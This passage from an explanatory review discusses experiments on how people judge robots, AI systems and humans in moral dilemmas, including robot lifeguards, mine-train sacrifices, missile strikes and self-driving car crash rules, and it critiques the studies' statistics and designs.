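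Study 4a contradicts that description. Participants disapproved of the android's decision to save the two drunk motorboaters, but found it no more wrong than the same decision made by a human.

Study 5 is just as hard to explain if people specially demand that robots favor the innocent. Fault was equal on both sides, so that demand gave people no reason to judge the android and the human differently, yet they were harsher on the android for saving fewer people. The demand would also predict a difference in Study 2c, where the two people in the water differed only in status and fault.

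People seem to apply roughly the same norms to human and android lifeguards, but they forgive the android less when it makes the worst available choice. Saving one drunk fisherman instead of two sober people saves fewer lives and favors the person at fault. Saving one person instead of two is also hard to justify when everyone is equally at fault. The android was judged most harshly relative to the human for these two choices. Saving two drunk people instead of one sober person saves an extra life, and the android's penalty for that choice was smaller in the Czech study and absent in Study 4a.

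This account doesn't fit all the results either. In Study 2c, saving the drunk motorboater had nothing in its favour, but robots did not reliably lose more approval than humans for doing it. In Studies 1 and 2b, robots lost approval for saving two drunk people even though that choice saved an extra life. Saving the drunk people was arguably the worst choice in those experiments, but it was also the worst choice for the participants in Study 4a who read about drunk motorboaters, and they were no harsher on the android. The account fits the larger experiments better than the smaller ones, which counts somewhat in its favour.

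Researchers can also easily make the account fit by deciding afterwards which choice was worst. In Study 5, Sundvall and colleagues expected people to object most when the android saved a guilty fisherman, but people objected most when it saved an innocent fisherman and left two innocent motorboaters. That result makes sense in hindsight, since two innocent people were left behind, but explaining it afterwards supports the account less than predicting it would have.

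The shape of the scale might explain part of the pattern. If most people give a good decision a 6 or 7, there is little room for a robot to score lower than a human. But that can't be the full explanation, because people gave low ratings to saving the drunk motorboaters in Study 4a, which left plenty of room for a difference.

Sundvall and colleagues also pooled their experiments in meta-analyses, measuring differences with Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d*. Overall, robots' decisions were rated 0.17 lower than humans'. The gap was 0.29 when the lifeguard saved people at fault and 0.06 when it saved innocent people, though the smaller gap was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.24 when the lifeguard saved one person and 0.12 when it saved two. Ratings therefore fell more for robots than for humans when the lifeguard violated either the norm of saving the innocent or the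 norm of saving more people.

One of the pooled analyses does favour the stronger claim. In it, fault affected people's judgments more for robots than for humans, while the effect of numbers did not reliably differ. But this was a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect. When the researchers allowed the effect to vary between studies, the difference between robots and humans was no longer statistically significant. Studies 4a and 4b gave conflicting results for the android that saved two drunk motorboaters, so it seems safer to let the effect vary.

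The difference in how people judge robots and humans is also small compared with the effect of whom the rescuer saves. In Study 4a, the match between who was drunk and who was saved explained about 41 percent of the variation in acceptability that other factors left over, while the difference in that pattern between the android and the human explained 0.3 percent. Designers who want to know which rescue people will approve of should therefore pay far more attention to who was drunk and who is saved than to whether people judge robots and humans differently.

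### Possible reasons for the stricter standard

In *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, a University of Helsinki statement about the research, Michael Laakasuo says people have similar expectations for robots and humans but expect robots to be better at meeting them. Jukka Sundvall suggests that a poor decision by a human may look like an understandable incident, while one by a robot looks like a programming error.

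The paper offers other possible explanations. People might sympathize with a lifeguard who has to make a terrible choice in seconds, and assume that a robot feels no such strain. They might also think that a robot has to justify being given the job. If a town replaces its lifeguard with a machine and the machine chooses badly, people may ask why the town bought it. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments measured none of them.

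Physical danger is another possible reason, and it deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Sundvall and colleagues note that a drowning person can endanger a human rescuer but not a robot. Pulling two panicking people out of cold water is presumably harder and more dangerous than pulling out one, so participants may have excused a human, but not an android, for saving the lone fisherman. This would explain why the android lost approval for saving fewer people in Studies 4a and 5, even if participants held humans and androids to the same moral standards. It would not explain why robots lost approval for saving *more* people in Studies 1 and 2b. An experiment could test the idea by having the human lifeguard steer a rescue boat by remote control from the shore.

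Sundvall and colleagues described the android only in words, so it is also unclear how people would react to one they could see. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, which used dilemmas about sacrificing people, an unsettling robot's appearance affected moral judgments when participants saw a photorealistic picture of its whole body, but not when they saw a symbolic picture of its face. Reactions to a written description may therefore be a poor guide to reactions to a real android.

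### Two against one

Every experiment that set fault against numbers used two people against one, so the larger group had close to the smallest possible advantage in numbers. Someone who would save one sober fisherman over two drunk motorboaters might not save him over five or fifty. Because no experiment varied the ratio, the results don't show at what ratio people would change their minds, or whether it would be lower for a robot.

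In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found that people considering the trolley problem were more willing to accept a utilitarian choice from a robot than from a human. The boating results seem to show the opposite, but the stories differ in several ways at once. The trolley usually threatens four or five people, nobody is at fault, and the agent can choose not to act. Sundvall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences matters.

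The experiments also tested only one kind of fault, drunk steering, which is reckless, familiar and easy to condemn. People might have more sympathy for a swimmer who ignored a warning flag or a family that stayed home during an evacuation order, so the results don't show that people want a disaster robot to rank everyone by how sensibly they behaved. Participants also knew for certain who was drunk. People who approve of a robot favoring the innocent may object if it has to judge innocence from camera images, because it could be wrong.

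Judging a decision is also different from setting a rule. Participants rated how acceptable or wrong a rescue was, or would be, but nobody asked them directly what the robot should do or how a town should program all its robots. One can reasonably infer that people who strongly disapprove of a decision want robots to avoid it, but the inference is weaker when both options get high ratings, as they did in the public survey when nobody was at fault.

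### Sharing scarce resources

Rescue also includes decisions about who gets a limited supply of something, such as medicine or places in intensive care. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff studied such decisions in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment: Value Forks in Moral Judgment* (2025). A value fork is a case where people think an AI should act differently from a human in the same situation. According to Chen and Xie's summary in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), people were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say that a human should.

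Maximizing benefit can conflict with fairness, as in Foot's example of the scarce drug. Giving the drug to the five patients produces the greatest benefit, but some people would consider it fairer to draw lots between the five and the one. This kind of fairness doesn't depend on innocence, since none of the patients is to blame for being ill.

As in the boating experiments, people in Kneer and Viehoff's study did not simply want machines to maximize the total good. But Kneer and Viehoff's result also suggests that people may hold machines to a different norm, not just enforce a shared one more strictly. Sundvall and colleagues mostly did not find this, but they asked how acceptable or wrong a decision was, whereas Kneer and Viehoff's finding concerns what an agent should do. People could recommend different choices to a doctor and a machine and still find either choice tolerable.

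Whether people expect different choices from humans and machines may also depend on the kind of dilemma. According to Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff think that such differences are unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people already favour saving the larger number whoever makes the choice. Similar reasoning might apply to the boats, since most people agree on whom to save when one side is drunk and the other sober. Scarce medicine may divide people more evenly, in which case who decides could influence them more.

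If people do want machines to be fairer than humans, they might want a lottery, priority for the sickest patient, or just a guarantee that the machine won't favour the rich. Each would require a different program. The boating experiments don't show which kind of fairness people want, because the lifeguard always picked a side and participants never judged a robot that tossed a coin.

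## Experiments on whether a robot should sacrifice one to save several

The boating experiments don't show what people think of a robot that kills someone, because the robot lifeguard never does. Much of the evidence on this comes from one story about a runaway mine train, which researchers have rewritten and retested since 2015. The first experiments suggested that people are more likely to want a robot than a human to sacrifice one person to save several. Later experiments mostly found that people want the same choice from both. Researchers have found a little more consistently that people blame robots and humans differently, but this difference also depends on the story's wording.

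In the story, a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail controls in a coal mine and notices four miners on a train with no brakes or steering. If nothing changes, the train will crash into a wall and kill them. Switching the train onto a side rail would slow it and save the four, but kill a miner working there with a headset on. The repairman or robot is in much the same position as Thomson's bystander, except that checking the rails is their job.

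### The first results

Malle and colleagues put the dilemma to 316 people in two online experiments. They asked whether diverting the train was permissible (a norm judgment). They also told participants what the repairman or robot had decided, and asked whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame it deserved. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice one person, although they generally thought a human was allowed to do so too.

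The answers about wrongness differed more sharply between the human and the robot. According to Scheutz and Malle's summary of the second experiment, 49 percent of participants called it wrong when the human diverted the train, and 15 percent when he did nothing. For the robot the order reversed, with 13 percent calling it wrong when it diverted the train and 30 percent when it did nothing.

Blame did not reverse in the same way, since participants blamed both the human and the robot more for killing one miner than for letting four die. But the gap was much smaller for the robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame for the human was 60 for diverting the train and 12 for doing nothing, compared with 40 and 29 for the robot.

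Only 13 percent of participants called the robot's decision wrong, yet the average blame for it was 40. These results are compatible because someone can think a robot chose correctly and still hold it partly responsible for a death. "People want utilitarian robots" is therefore a poor summary even of the original experiments. The samples were also small, since 316 people were divided between two experiments and several versions of the story.

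### The robot's appearance

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) added drawings because a reader told only about a "repair robot" might picture a metal box on wheels or something close to a person. Some participants saw a mechanical-looking robot and others a humanoid one, with the same text. Other groups read about a human or about a stationary AI that monitored the mine through cameras.

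In the first of three experiments, with 633 participants, people blamed a human more for diverting a train to sacrifice one person and save several (47.9) than for doing nothing (27.8). They blamed a mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31.4) than for diverting the train (24.0). They blamed a humanoid robot and an AI, like the human, more for diverting the train. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tentatively concluded that people find the sacrifice more acceptable from a robot only if it looks like a machine.

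The experiment does not sufficiently support that conclusion. The mechanical robot differed reliably from the human and the humanoid robot did not, but this doesn't establish that the two robots differed from each other. When the researchers compared them directly, the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

The second experiment was the largest, with 941 participants, and it failed to replicate the result. People blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for doing nothing. In the third, with 423 participants, the agent instead intervened by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the track. The original pattern returned, but weakly. With pictures, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot had a *p*-value of 0.08. Without pictures, the paper reports 0.031, but the test statistic gives about 0.06 on the usual two-sided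 test.

People's judgments of wrongness did not reliably differ between the human and the robot in any of the three experiments, so the most striking result from 2015 was not replicated. The difference in blame between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the story described the choice as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of whether to switch it onto a side rail.

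Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, studied robots that look almost human. The "uncanny valley" is the unease people often feel about artificial figures that are nearly, but not quite, lifelike. The researchers showed 150 visitors to a Finnish library, and then 398 people online, one of four pictures:

- a man
- Asimo, a plainly robotic machine made by Honda
- Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*
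- "iClooney," a blend of Sonny with a human face

Participants read several sacrificial dilemmas and rated how moral the pictured agent's decisions were. They rated the man's and Asimo's decisions similarly, but rated Sonny's and iClooney's lower, by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in the larger study. In that study, they also rated refusing to sacrifice someone about 1.1 points more moral than making the sacrifice, and this preference did not reliably differ between the four agents.

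These results may be compatible with the 2016 ones, despite the apparent conflict with the finding that a humanlike body made people treat a robot more like a human. The 2016 experiments tested which decision earned an agent more blame, while Laakasuo and colleagues looked mainly at how people rated an agent regardless of its decision. People could prefer the same choice from an android as from a human and still rate the android's decision slightly worse, whatever it chose.

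The larger 2021 study raises some doubt about the 2016 finding. If people are more willing to accept sacrifices by machines that look like machines, participants should have marked Asimo down less than the others for choosing the sacrifice, but they did not reliably do so. However, Asimo has a head, arms and legs, so it isn't an ideal stand-in for the mechanical robot.

Neither set of experiments supports the idea that a robot's appearance affects people's judgments by changing how capable it seems. Participants rated Asimo, Sonny and iClooney similarly for agency, the capacity to think and act, and in the 2016 experiments the pictures did not change what people believed robots in general could do.

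### Killing someone as a means

In the usual mine story, the miner's death is a side effect, because the side rail itself slows the train. Scheutz and Malle rewrote it so that the train slows *because* it hits the miner. They expected people to object more to this version, and wanted to know whether people would still be more lenient toward a robot than toward a human.

This time, neither judgments of wrongness nor blame differed reliably between the repairman and the robot. Among 199 participants, 36 percent thought it wrong to divert the train and 16 percent thought it wrong not to. Average blame was 41.6 for diverting and 21.5 for doing nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people may accept a robot causing a death as a side effect but hold it to the same standard as a human when it uses someone as a means. They also admit that the 2015 story was slightly ambiguous, so some participants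 may have thought the human was using the miner while the robot was not.

The story's new wording may be a simpler explanation. The choice in the rewritten story is whether to "direct the train toward the single miner," and in 2016 that phrase was enough to remove the difference in blame, when the death was still a side effect. The statements that the four "can be saved" and "would survive" are also new. Any of these changes could have produced the result, so it is weak evidence about means and side effects.

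Participants judged a human and a robot in the same situation, one after the other. Fourteen percent called the human's inaction wrong if they judged him first, compared with 35 percent if they had just judged a robot that did nothing. The order of the questions alone caused this shift, which is larger than most of the human-robot differences in this research.

Chu and Liu (2023), in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, asked some participants what a human or robot should do, and asked others to judge what it had done. In the trolley case, where the death is a side effect, people wanted both humans and robots to save the larger number. In the footbridge case, where the person is used as a means, more people thought a robot should push the person than thought a human should. This is nearly the opposite of what Scheutz and Malle found in the mine, where using someone as a means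 seemed to remove the difference between humans and robots.

A third set of experiments supports neither view. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues asked undergraduates to judge a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program." In the trolley experiment, participants blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32 on a 100-point scale), whether or not it diverted the trolley, but did not rate its decision as more wrong or less permissible. In the footbridge experiment, they rated pushing someone as far worse than doing nothing, and whether the worker or the AI did the pushing made no reliable difference.

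When Zhang, Wu and colleagues gave a third group both dilemmas, participants no longer reliably blamed the AI more than the worker in the trolley case, but they did find its behavior less permissible. The footbridge case again showed no reliable difference.

The footbridge case confounds using someone as a means with physical force, because it also replaces a switch with a push. People may recoil from a person who could push a stranger to his death and feel this less about a robot, even if they apply the same principle about means to both. It is also hard to picture an artificial intelligence *program* pushing anybody. A better experiment would vary the two features separately, testing both the switch and the push with the death as a means and as a side effect.

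### Judging the people who program the robot

A robot in a mine didn't decide by itself how to value lives. Chen and Xie tested whether people judge its choice differently when the story mentions the engineers who programmed it. They distinguish three possible targets for someone designing such a robot:

1. how a person should act in the situation
2. how a machine should act in the same situation
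3. how a designer should program the machine to act

Most earlier studies compared only how people and machines should act, and seemed to assume that what a machine should do also determines what its designer should do.

In August 2025, Chen and Xie recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and randomly gave each one of four versions of the mine story. Participants answered yes or no to whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the last version, they judged whether the engineers could, or should, program the robot to divert the train.

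| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a mention of the engineers who programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants were equally likely to say that the repairman and the robot were permitted to divert the train. The share who said the robot should divert it was 5.6 percentage points higher than for the repairman, but this difference could be due to chance. When participants were told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, support for diverting the train fell by about 10 points on both questions. When participants judged the engineers instead, 13.4 points fewer said they should program the robot to divert the train than said the robot should divert it when its programming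 wasn't mentioned.

Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter rules against harm once they notice the humans behind a machine. There is good evidence that people want something different from designers than from a robot that seems to act by itself, but weaker evidence that they distinguish between designers and an ordinary person at the switch. Engineers scored 8.2 points below the repairman on permissibility and 7.8 points below him on what should happen, and both differences were of borderline statistical significance. Clear majorities also favored diverting the train in every version, so a designer who looked only at what most people want would reach the same decision whether people were judging the robot, the engineers or the repairman.

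The practical lesson may be more about how surveys are worded. Participants presumably already knew that someone programs a repair robot, so the extra words told them little. If such a reminder can move support by 10 points, a company could measure noticeably different public approval for the same machine depending on whether its questionnaire mentions the engineers.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop in support. People may accept a tragic choice in an emergency but dislike making it a standing rule, or they may object to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions at all. Participants wrote a sentence or two explaining their answers, and a language model sorted these explanations by theme. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 12.4 percent of explanations about the programmed robot but only 5.6 percent of those about the engineers. Support for diverting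 the train was similarly low in both groups, so the objection to delegation probably can't explain the whole drop. The explanation about standing rules remains a guess, because Chen and Xie didn't vary whether the decision was a one-off.

The argument for setting policies in advance might lead one to expect more support for programming the sacrifice than for approving it in the moment. But that argument works best for rescue, and a policy of killing one person to save several is closer to the surgeon's case. This makes it less surprising if people do dislike the standing rule.

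Some participants also answered the two questions differently. Forty-three said that diverting the train was permissible but should not happen, which makes sense if an agent may do something without having to. Another 89 said that it was impermissible but should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that these people thought the duty to save lives outweighed the rule against killing, even though that rule still applied. Some of them may instead have taken "permissible" to mean permitted by the mine's rules. Either way, asking people what a machine *may* do can produce different answers from asking what it *should* do.

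The story didn't specify how the engineers had programmed the robot. People might object more to an engineer who writes an explicit rule about whom to kill than to one who trains a system on data and can't fully predict what it will do. Familiarity with AI seemed to make little difference, since how much people knew about AI, how often they used it and whether they had formal training in it didn't predict their answers.

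### A missile strike

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, presents the dilemma in a military setting, where humans kill under orders. In its scenario, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child enters the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

Most participants thought the agent should launch, whether it was the pilot (83 percent), the drone (80 percent) or the AI (83 percent). But afterwards they judged the pilot's decisions differently from the machines'. In the first study, 26 percent thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 percent thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, the figures were 20 percent for cancelling and 28 percent for launching. Blame followed a similar pattern, although the effect was small (*d* = 0.22).

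This reverses the result from the mine, where people judged the human more harshly for killing, and it counts against the idea that people simply allow machines, but not humans, to sacrifice someone. The researchers suggest that people excuse a human pilot for launching because he is following orders and blame him for cancelling because he is defying them, while a machine seems to stand outside the chain of command. To test this, they gave another pilot full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the gap was only 8.5 points for the authorized pilot. That fits the explanation, though the comparison narrowly missed statistical significance.

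Another weakness of the first study is that it excluded participants who denied that a machine could be a moral agent. This removed 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone. The researchers note that most of these people assigned the machine little or no blame, so including them would mainly lower its average blame rating. But the half of the drone group that remained was unusual, and the researchers did not apply the same filter to those who read about the pilot, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

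### Where the results agree

Several studies have not supported the claim that people hold robots to a more utilitarian norm than humans. Chen and Xie found no reliable difference between the repairman and the robot, Chu and Liu found similar norms in the trolley case, and participants in the missile studies wanted the same decision from human and machine. According to Chen and Xie, a 2025 paper by Malle and colleagues reached the same conclusion about trolley-style dilemmas after thirteen studies. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, cite several studies in which people wanted similar choices from human drivers and self-driving cars. The footbridge dilemma may be an exception.

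Blame is harder to summarize. Chen and Xie report that the main difference across the thirteen studies was that people blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. The separate averages available from earlier switch and chute experiments show the same tendency:

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Machine acts | Machine does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
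| Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016, first experiment, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Same paper, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Same paper, third experiment, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023, first experiment | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Same paper, third experiment, trolley case | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

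In every row, participants blamed the machine more than the human for doing nothing. Some of these gaps are only a few points and would not be convincing alone. The table also omits less favorable evidence, including the failed 2016 replication and Scheutz and Malle's version, in which agent type made no reliable difference. Still, the consistency is notable because many participants refuse to blame a robot at all. In the first 2016 experiment, about a third rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, often by setting the scale to zero, which lowers the machine's average.

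Sympathy is one plausible explanation. Most people can imagine being unable to send a train into a stranger, and may forgive a repairman who freezes at the switch. They have less reason to think that a robot froze. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) draw on more than 80 experiments to suggest another explanation, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. People may therefore blame a robot for the worse outcome when it lets four miners die, but excuse a human who does the same without intending to kill anyone.

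That theory predicts the largest human-machine difference when the killing is most clearly intentional, as on the footbridge. Chu and Liu found such a difference, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not.

People do not always blame machines and humans differently. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied agents that followed or violated a norm. Violators got more blame, and in two studies this effect was no different for machines than for humans. In a third study, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, regardless of which was the machine. These findings needn't contradict the mine-train results. People have little to disagree about when an agent plainly breaks a norm, but in the mine, saving lives conflicts with not killing. This leaves more room for excuses, which people may accept more readily from a human.

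### Saving more people or disliking an idle robot

People may blame robots more for doing nothing without wanting them to maximize the number of survivors. In the mine story, as in other switch cases, the choice that saves more people is also the one where the robot acts, so a wish to save more lives and a dislike of idle robots produce the same answer. The problem may be worse here than usual, since checking the rail controls is the robot's job.

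To separate the motives, researchers need cases where acting saves *fewer* people. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point to a model by Gawronski and colleagues that uses such cases. It assumes that a person answers according to consequences with probability *C*. Failing that, they follow the relevant moral norm with probability *N*, and failing that too, they simply favor inaction with probability *I*. When a norm forbids the act but acting saves more lives, the chance that they endorse acting is

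*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

If acting saves fewer lives, consequences also count against it, and the chance is only

(1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Suppose that when a human is at the switch, *C* is 0.5, *N* is 0.4 and *I* is 0.5, so 65 percent of people want the human to divert the train to save four. Suppose also that about 72 percent want a robot to do it. People may care more about consequences when a robot decides, which would raise *C* to 0.6. Or *C* may stay the same while people are less willing to let a robot do nothing, which would lower *I* to 0.25. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ordinary mine story alone, because both produce a figure of about 72 percent.

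Researchers could distinguish the explanations by reversing the numbers, so that diverting the train killed four people to save one. For the human, 15 percent of people would still want him to act. For the robot, the figure would fall to 12 percent if people cared more about consequences, but rise to about 22 percent if they disliked idleness. Other researchers have criticized this model and proposed alternatives, but they would need some version of the reversed case with any model.

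The missile studies don't solve the problem. Cancelling an approved strike means overruling commanders, which is very different from doing nothing. If people disliked machines doing nothing and saw cancelling that way, they should have given the drone and the AI extra blame for it, but they gave the extra blame to the pilot.

The best evidence that the number of people saved affects judgments of robots, separately from any dislike of inaction, comes from Sundvall and colleagues' boat dilemmas, in which the rescuer always saved someone. When both parties were equally at fault, participants judged an android more harshly than a human for saving one person instead of two. But the android killed nobody, so the result doesn't show that people want a robot to kill one person to save several others.

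## The gap between approving a rule and accepting a machine that follows it

People who judge the robot in the mine or the robot lifeguard have nothing at stake, but someone who approves of a self-driving car's rule may one day ride in that car. In surveys from 2015, most Americans said that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they were much less keen to own such a car.

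### Approving and buying

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Participants also rated the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), and the median answer was 85.

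The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the car could save only one pedestrian, average approval for sacrificing the passenger was 23 percent, and it rose with the number of lives at stake. Participants therefore seemed to accept the sacrifice because it saved more people, not because they thought pedestrians had a better claim than passengers.

In the third survey (259 people), participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. On average, they rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale even when a relative was in the car. But their median likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers was 50 out of 100, compared with only 19 for one that minimizes casualties.

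In the fourth survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among several crash rules three times, to show how moral they thought each rule was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars following it, and how likely they were to buy a car that did. A rule that kills the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own. This gap is smaller than the one in the third survey. At least half the participants gave 33 or more points to buying a car that might kill them, so they were not insisting that their own car always protect them.

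### Why this is a social dilemma

An invented example shows how a whole town can prefer one kind of car and buy the other. Suppose everyone in the town both drives alone and walks. Each year, each car has a one-in-a-million chance of an emergency in which it must kill either its driver or five pedestrians. If every car protects its occupant, each resident's yearly risk of dying in such an emergency is about five in a million, all of it while walking. If every car saves the most people, the risk is one in a million, all of it while driving. Your own risk depends on your car and everyone else's:

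| | Other cars save the most | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car saves the most | 1 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 5 in a million |

You are slightly safer in a car that protects you, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys such a car, everyone faces a risk of five in a million instead of one in a million. Bonnefon and colleagues compare this with childhood vaccination, where some parents object to a requirement because they perceive a risk to their own child, even though refusing puts other people at risk.

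The usual remedy for such a dilemma is a law that binds everyone, so the last two surveys measured attitudes toward one. In the fifth (376 people), participants thought the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for human drivers, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint even when the algorithm would save ten people. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimize casualties.

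The survey did not include a regulation that protected passengers, so some of that drop may come from a dislike of government rules in general. Still, Bonnefon and colleagues argued from it that a law meant to save lives could put people off safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose self-driving cars would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 100, and a casualty-minimizing rule would save another five people a year. If the rule delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save that many.

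People's views of such a law might change once it existed. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, gave all participants the same dilemma but varied the law that applied to it. More people thought that morality required sacrificing the passenger when they read that cars had to minimize casualties by law, without favoring their own passengers. This suggests that passing such a law could increase moral support for it, although people who believe the sacrifice is required may still not want to buy the car.

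### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Answers may also depend on whether a survey gives people the perspective of a passenger or a pedestrian. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 184 volunteers in virtual reality. Each person watched a series of emergencies from one position, as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. The car had a human driver for some participants and drove itself for others. Participants saw the car veer each way, with the animation stopping just before impact, and chose the more acceptable action.

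In one scene, the car could hit two pedestrians or endanger its own two occupants, so the same number of people were at risk either way. When the alternative to hitting the pedestrians was a parked van, nearly everyone preferred the van. When it was a cliff edge, opinion split almost evenly and depended on whether people judged as passengers, pedestrians or observers. The odds of choosing the cliff were 5.3 times as high for observers as for passengers, which is like the difference between 69 and 30 percent, and 3.6 times as high for pedestrians as for passengers.

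However, when the car threatened two groups of pedestrians, participants did not reliably favor the group they were standing in. Most preferred to endanger the smaller group, even if it was on the sidewalk and the larger one was in the road.

Kallioinen and colleagues then showed 368 people online simpler animations in which a car could either hit one to four pedestrians or swerve into a freight train, endangering its only occupant. For self-driving cars, participants became more willing to accept the swerve once there were two pedestrians, whether they viewed the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. For human drivers, this shift came at three pedestrians for participants viewing the scene as passengers and at four for observers, while those viewing it as pedestrians already leaned toward the swerve when only one pedestrian was in danger.

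Those results could mean that people judge self-driving cars more impartially than human drivers, but the evidence is weak. The thresholds depend on which comparisons reached statistical significance, and the passengers' shift at two pedestrians narrowly missed it (*p* = 0.06).

Larger studies also found a self-protective bias, though a limited one. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports seven studies modeled on the Moral Machine, a worldwide online game, which collected more than 12,000 decisions in the United States and Denmark. According to the summary of this research in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

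### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Another way to deal with self-interest is to hide from people which role they will have. John Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own place in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this idea to the car dilemma in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. They asked participants to imagine having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. Swerving would kill the passenger but spare the pedestrians, so it gave each participant a 90 percent chance of survival, compared with 10 percent if the car stayed on course.

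People who had done the exercise were more likely to favor a policy that saves the most lives. The effect also appeared in a medical dilemma and in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues report that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspectives can explain the effect.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that nine-in-ten odds of being a pedestrian make saving the pedestrians the selfish choice. That is true, but Rawls meant the veil to work this way. He assumed that people behind it would look after themselves, and that not knowing who they were would make the result fair. The objection does show that the exercise need not make anyone less selfish. In a separate experiment, Martin and two coauthors gave people even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Support for saving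 the most people still rose, and people's willingness to buy such a car matched their moral judgments more closely.

Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, lifted the veil in stages for 239 Italians. A car with one passenger was about to hit three pedestrians and could make one of three maneuvers:

- **Save the most:** each pedestrian has a 99 percent chance of survival and the passenger has 1 percent.
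- **Protect the passenger:** the passenger and one pedestrian have a 99 percent chance, and the other two pedestrians have 1 percent.
- **Maximin:** nobody's chance is below 38 percent.

On average, 2.98 people survive the first maneuver, 2.00 the second and 2.08 the third.

| What participants knew | Save the most | Protect the passenger | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four survival chances | 64% | 4% | 33% |
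| Everyone's role except their own | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| They were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| They were a pedestrian | 72% | 5% | 23% |

Learning their own role clearly changed people's choices. Yet only 28 percent of those in the passenger's role chose to protect the passenger outright. More of them chose maximin, which raised the passenger's chance of survival from 1 to 42 percent and lowered the pedestrians' chance.

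The popularity of maximin behind the veil is harder to explain by self-interest. If participants were equally likely to be any of the four people, maximin gave them a 52 percent chance of survival, while saving the most people gave them about 75 percent. A sizable minority apparently cared about spreading the risk. However, everyone went through the stages in the same order, and Bruno and colleagues say that the order of information seems to affect the results.

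At the end of the study, the participants said they would rather buy a car that saves the most people than one that protects its passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues found the opposite. Perhaps seeing the accident from several sides changed the participants' preferences, or perhaps they wanted to be consistent with the answers they had just given.

### Imagined purchases and real rides

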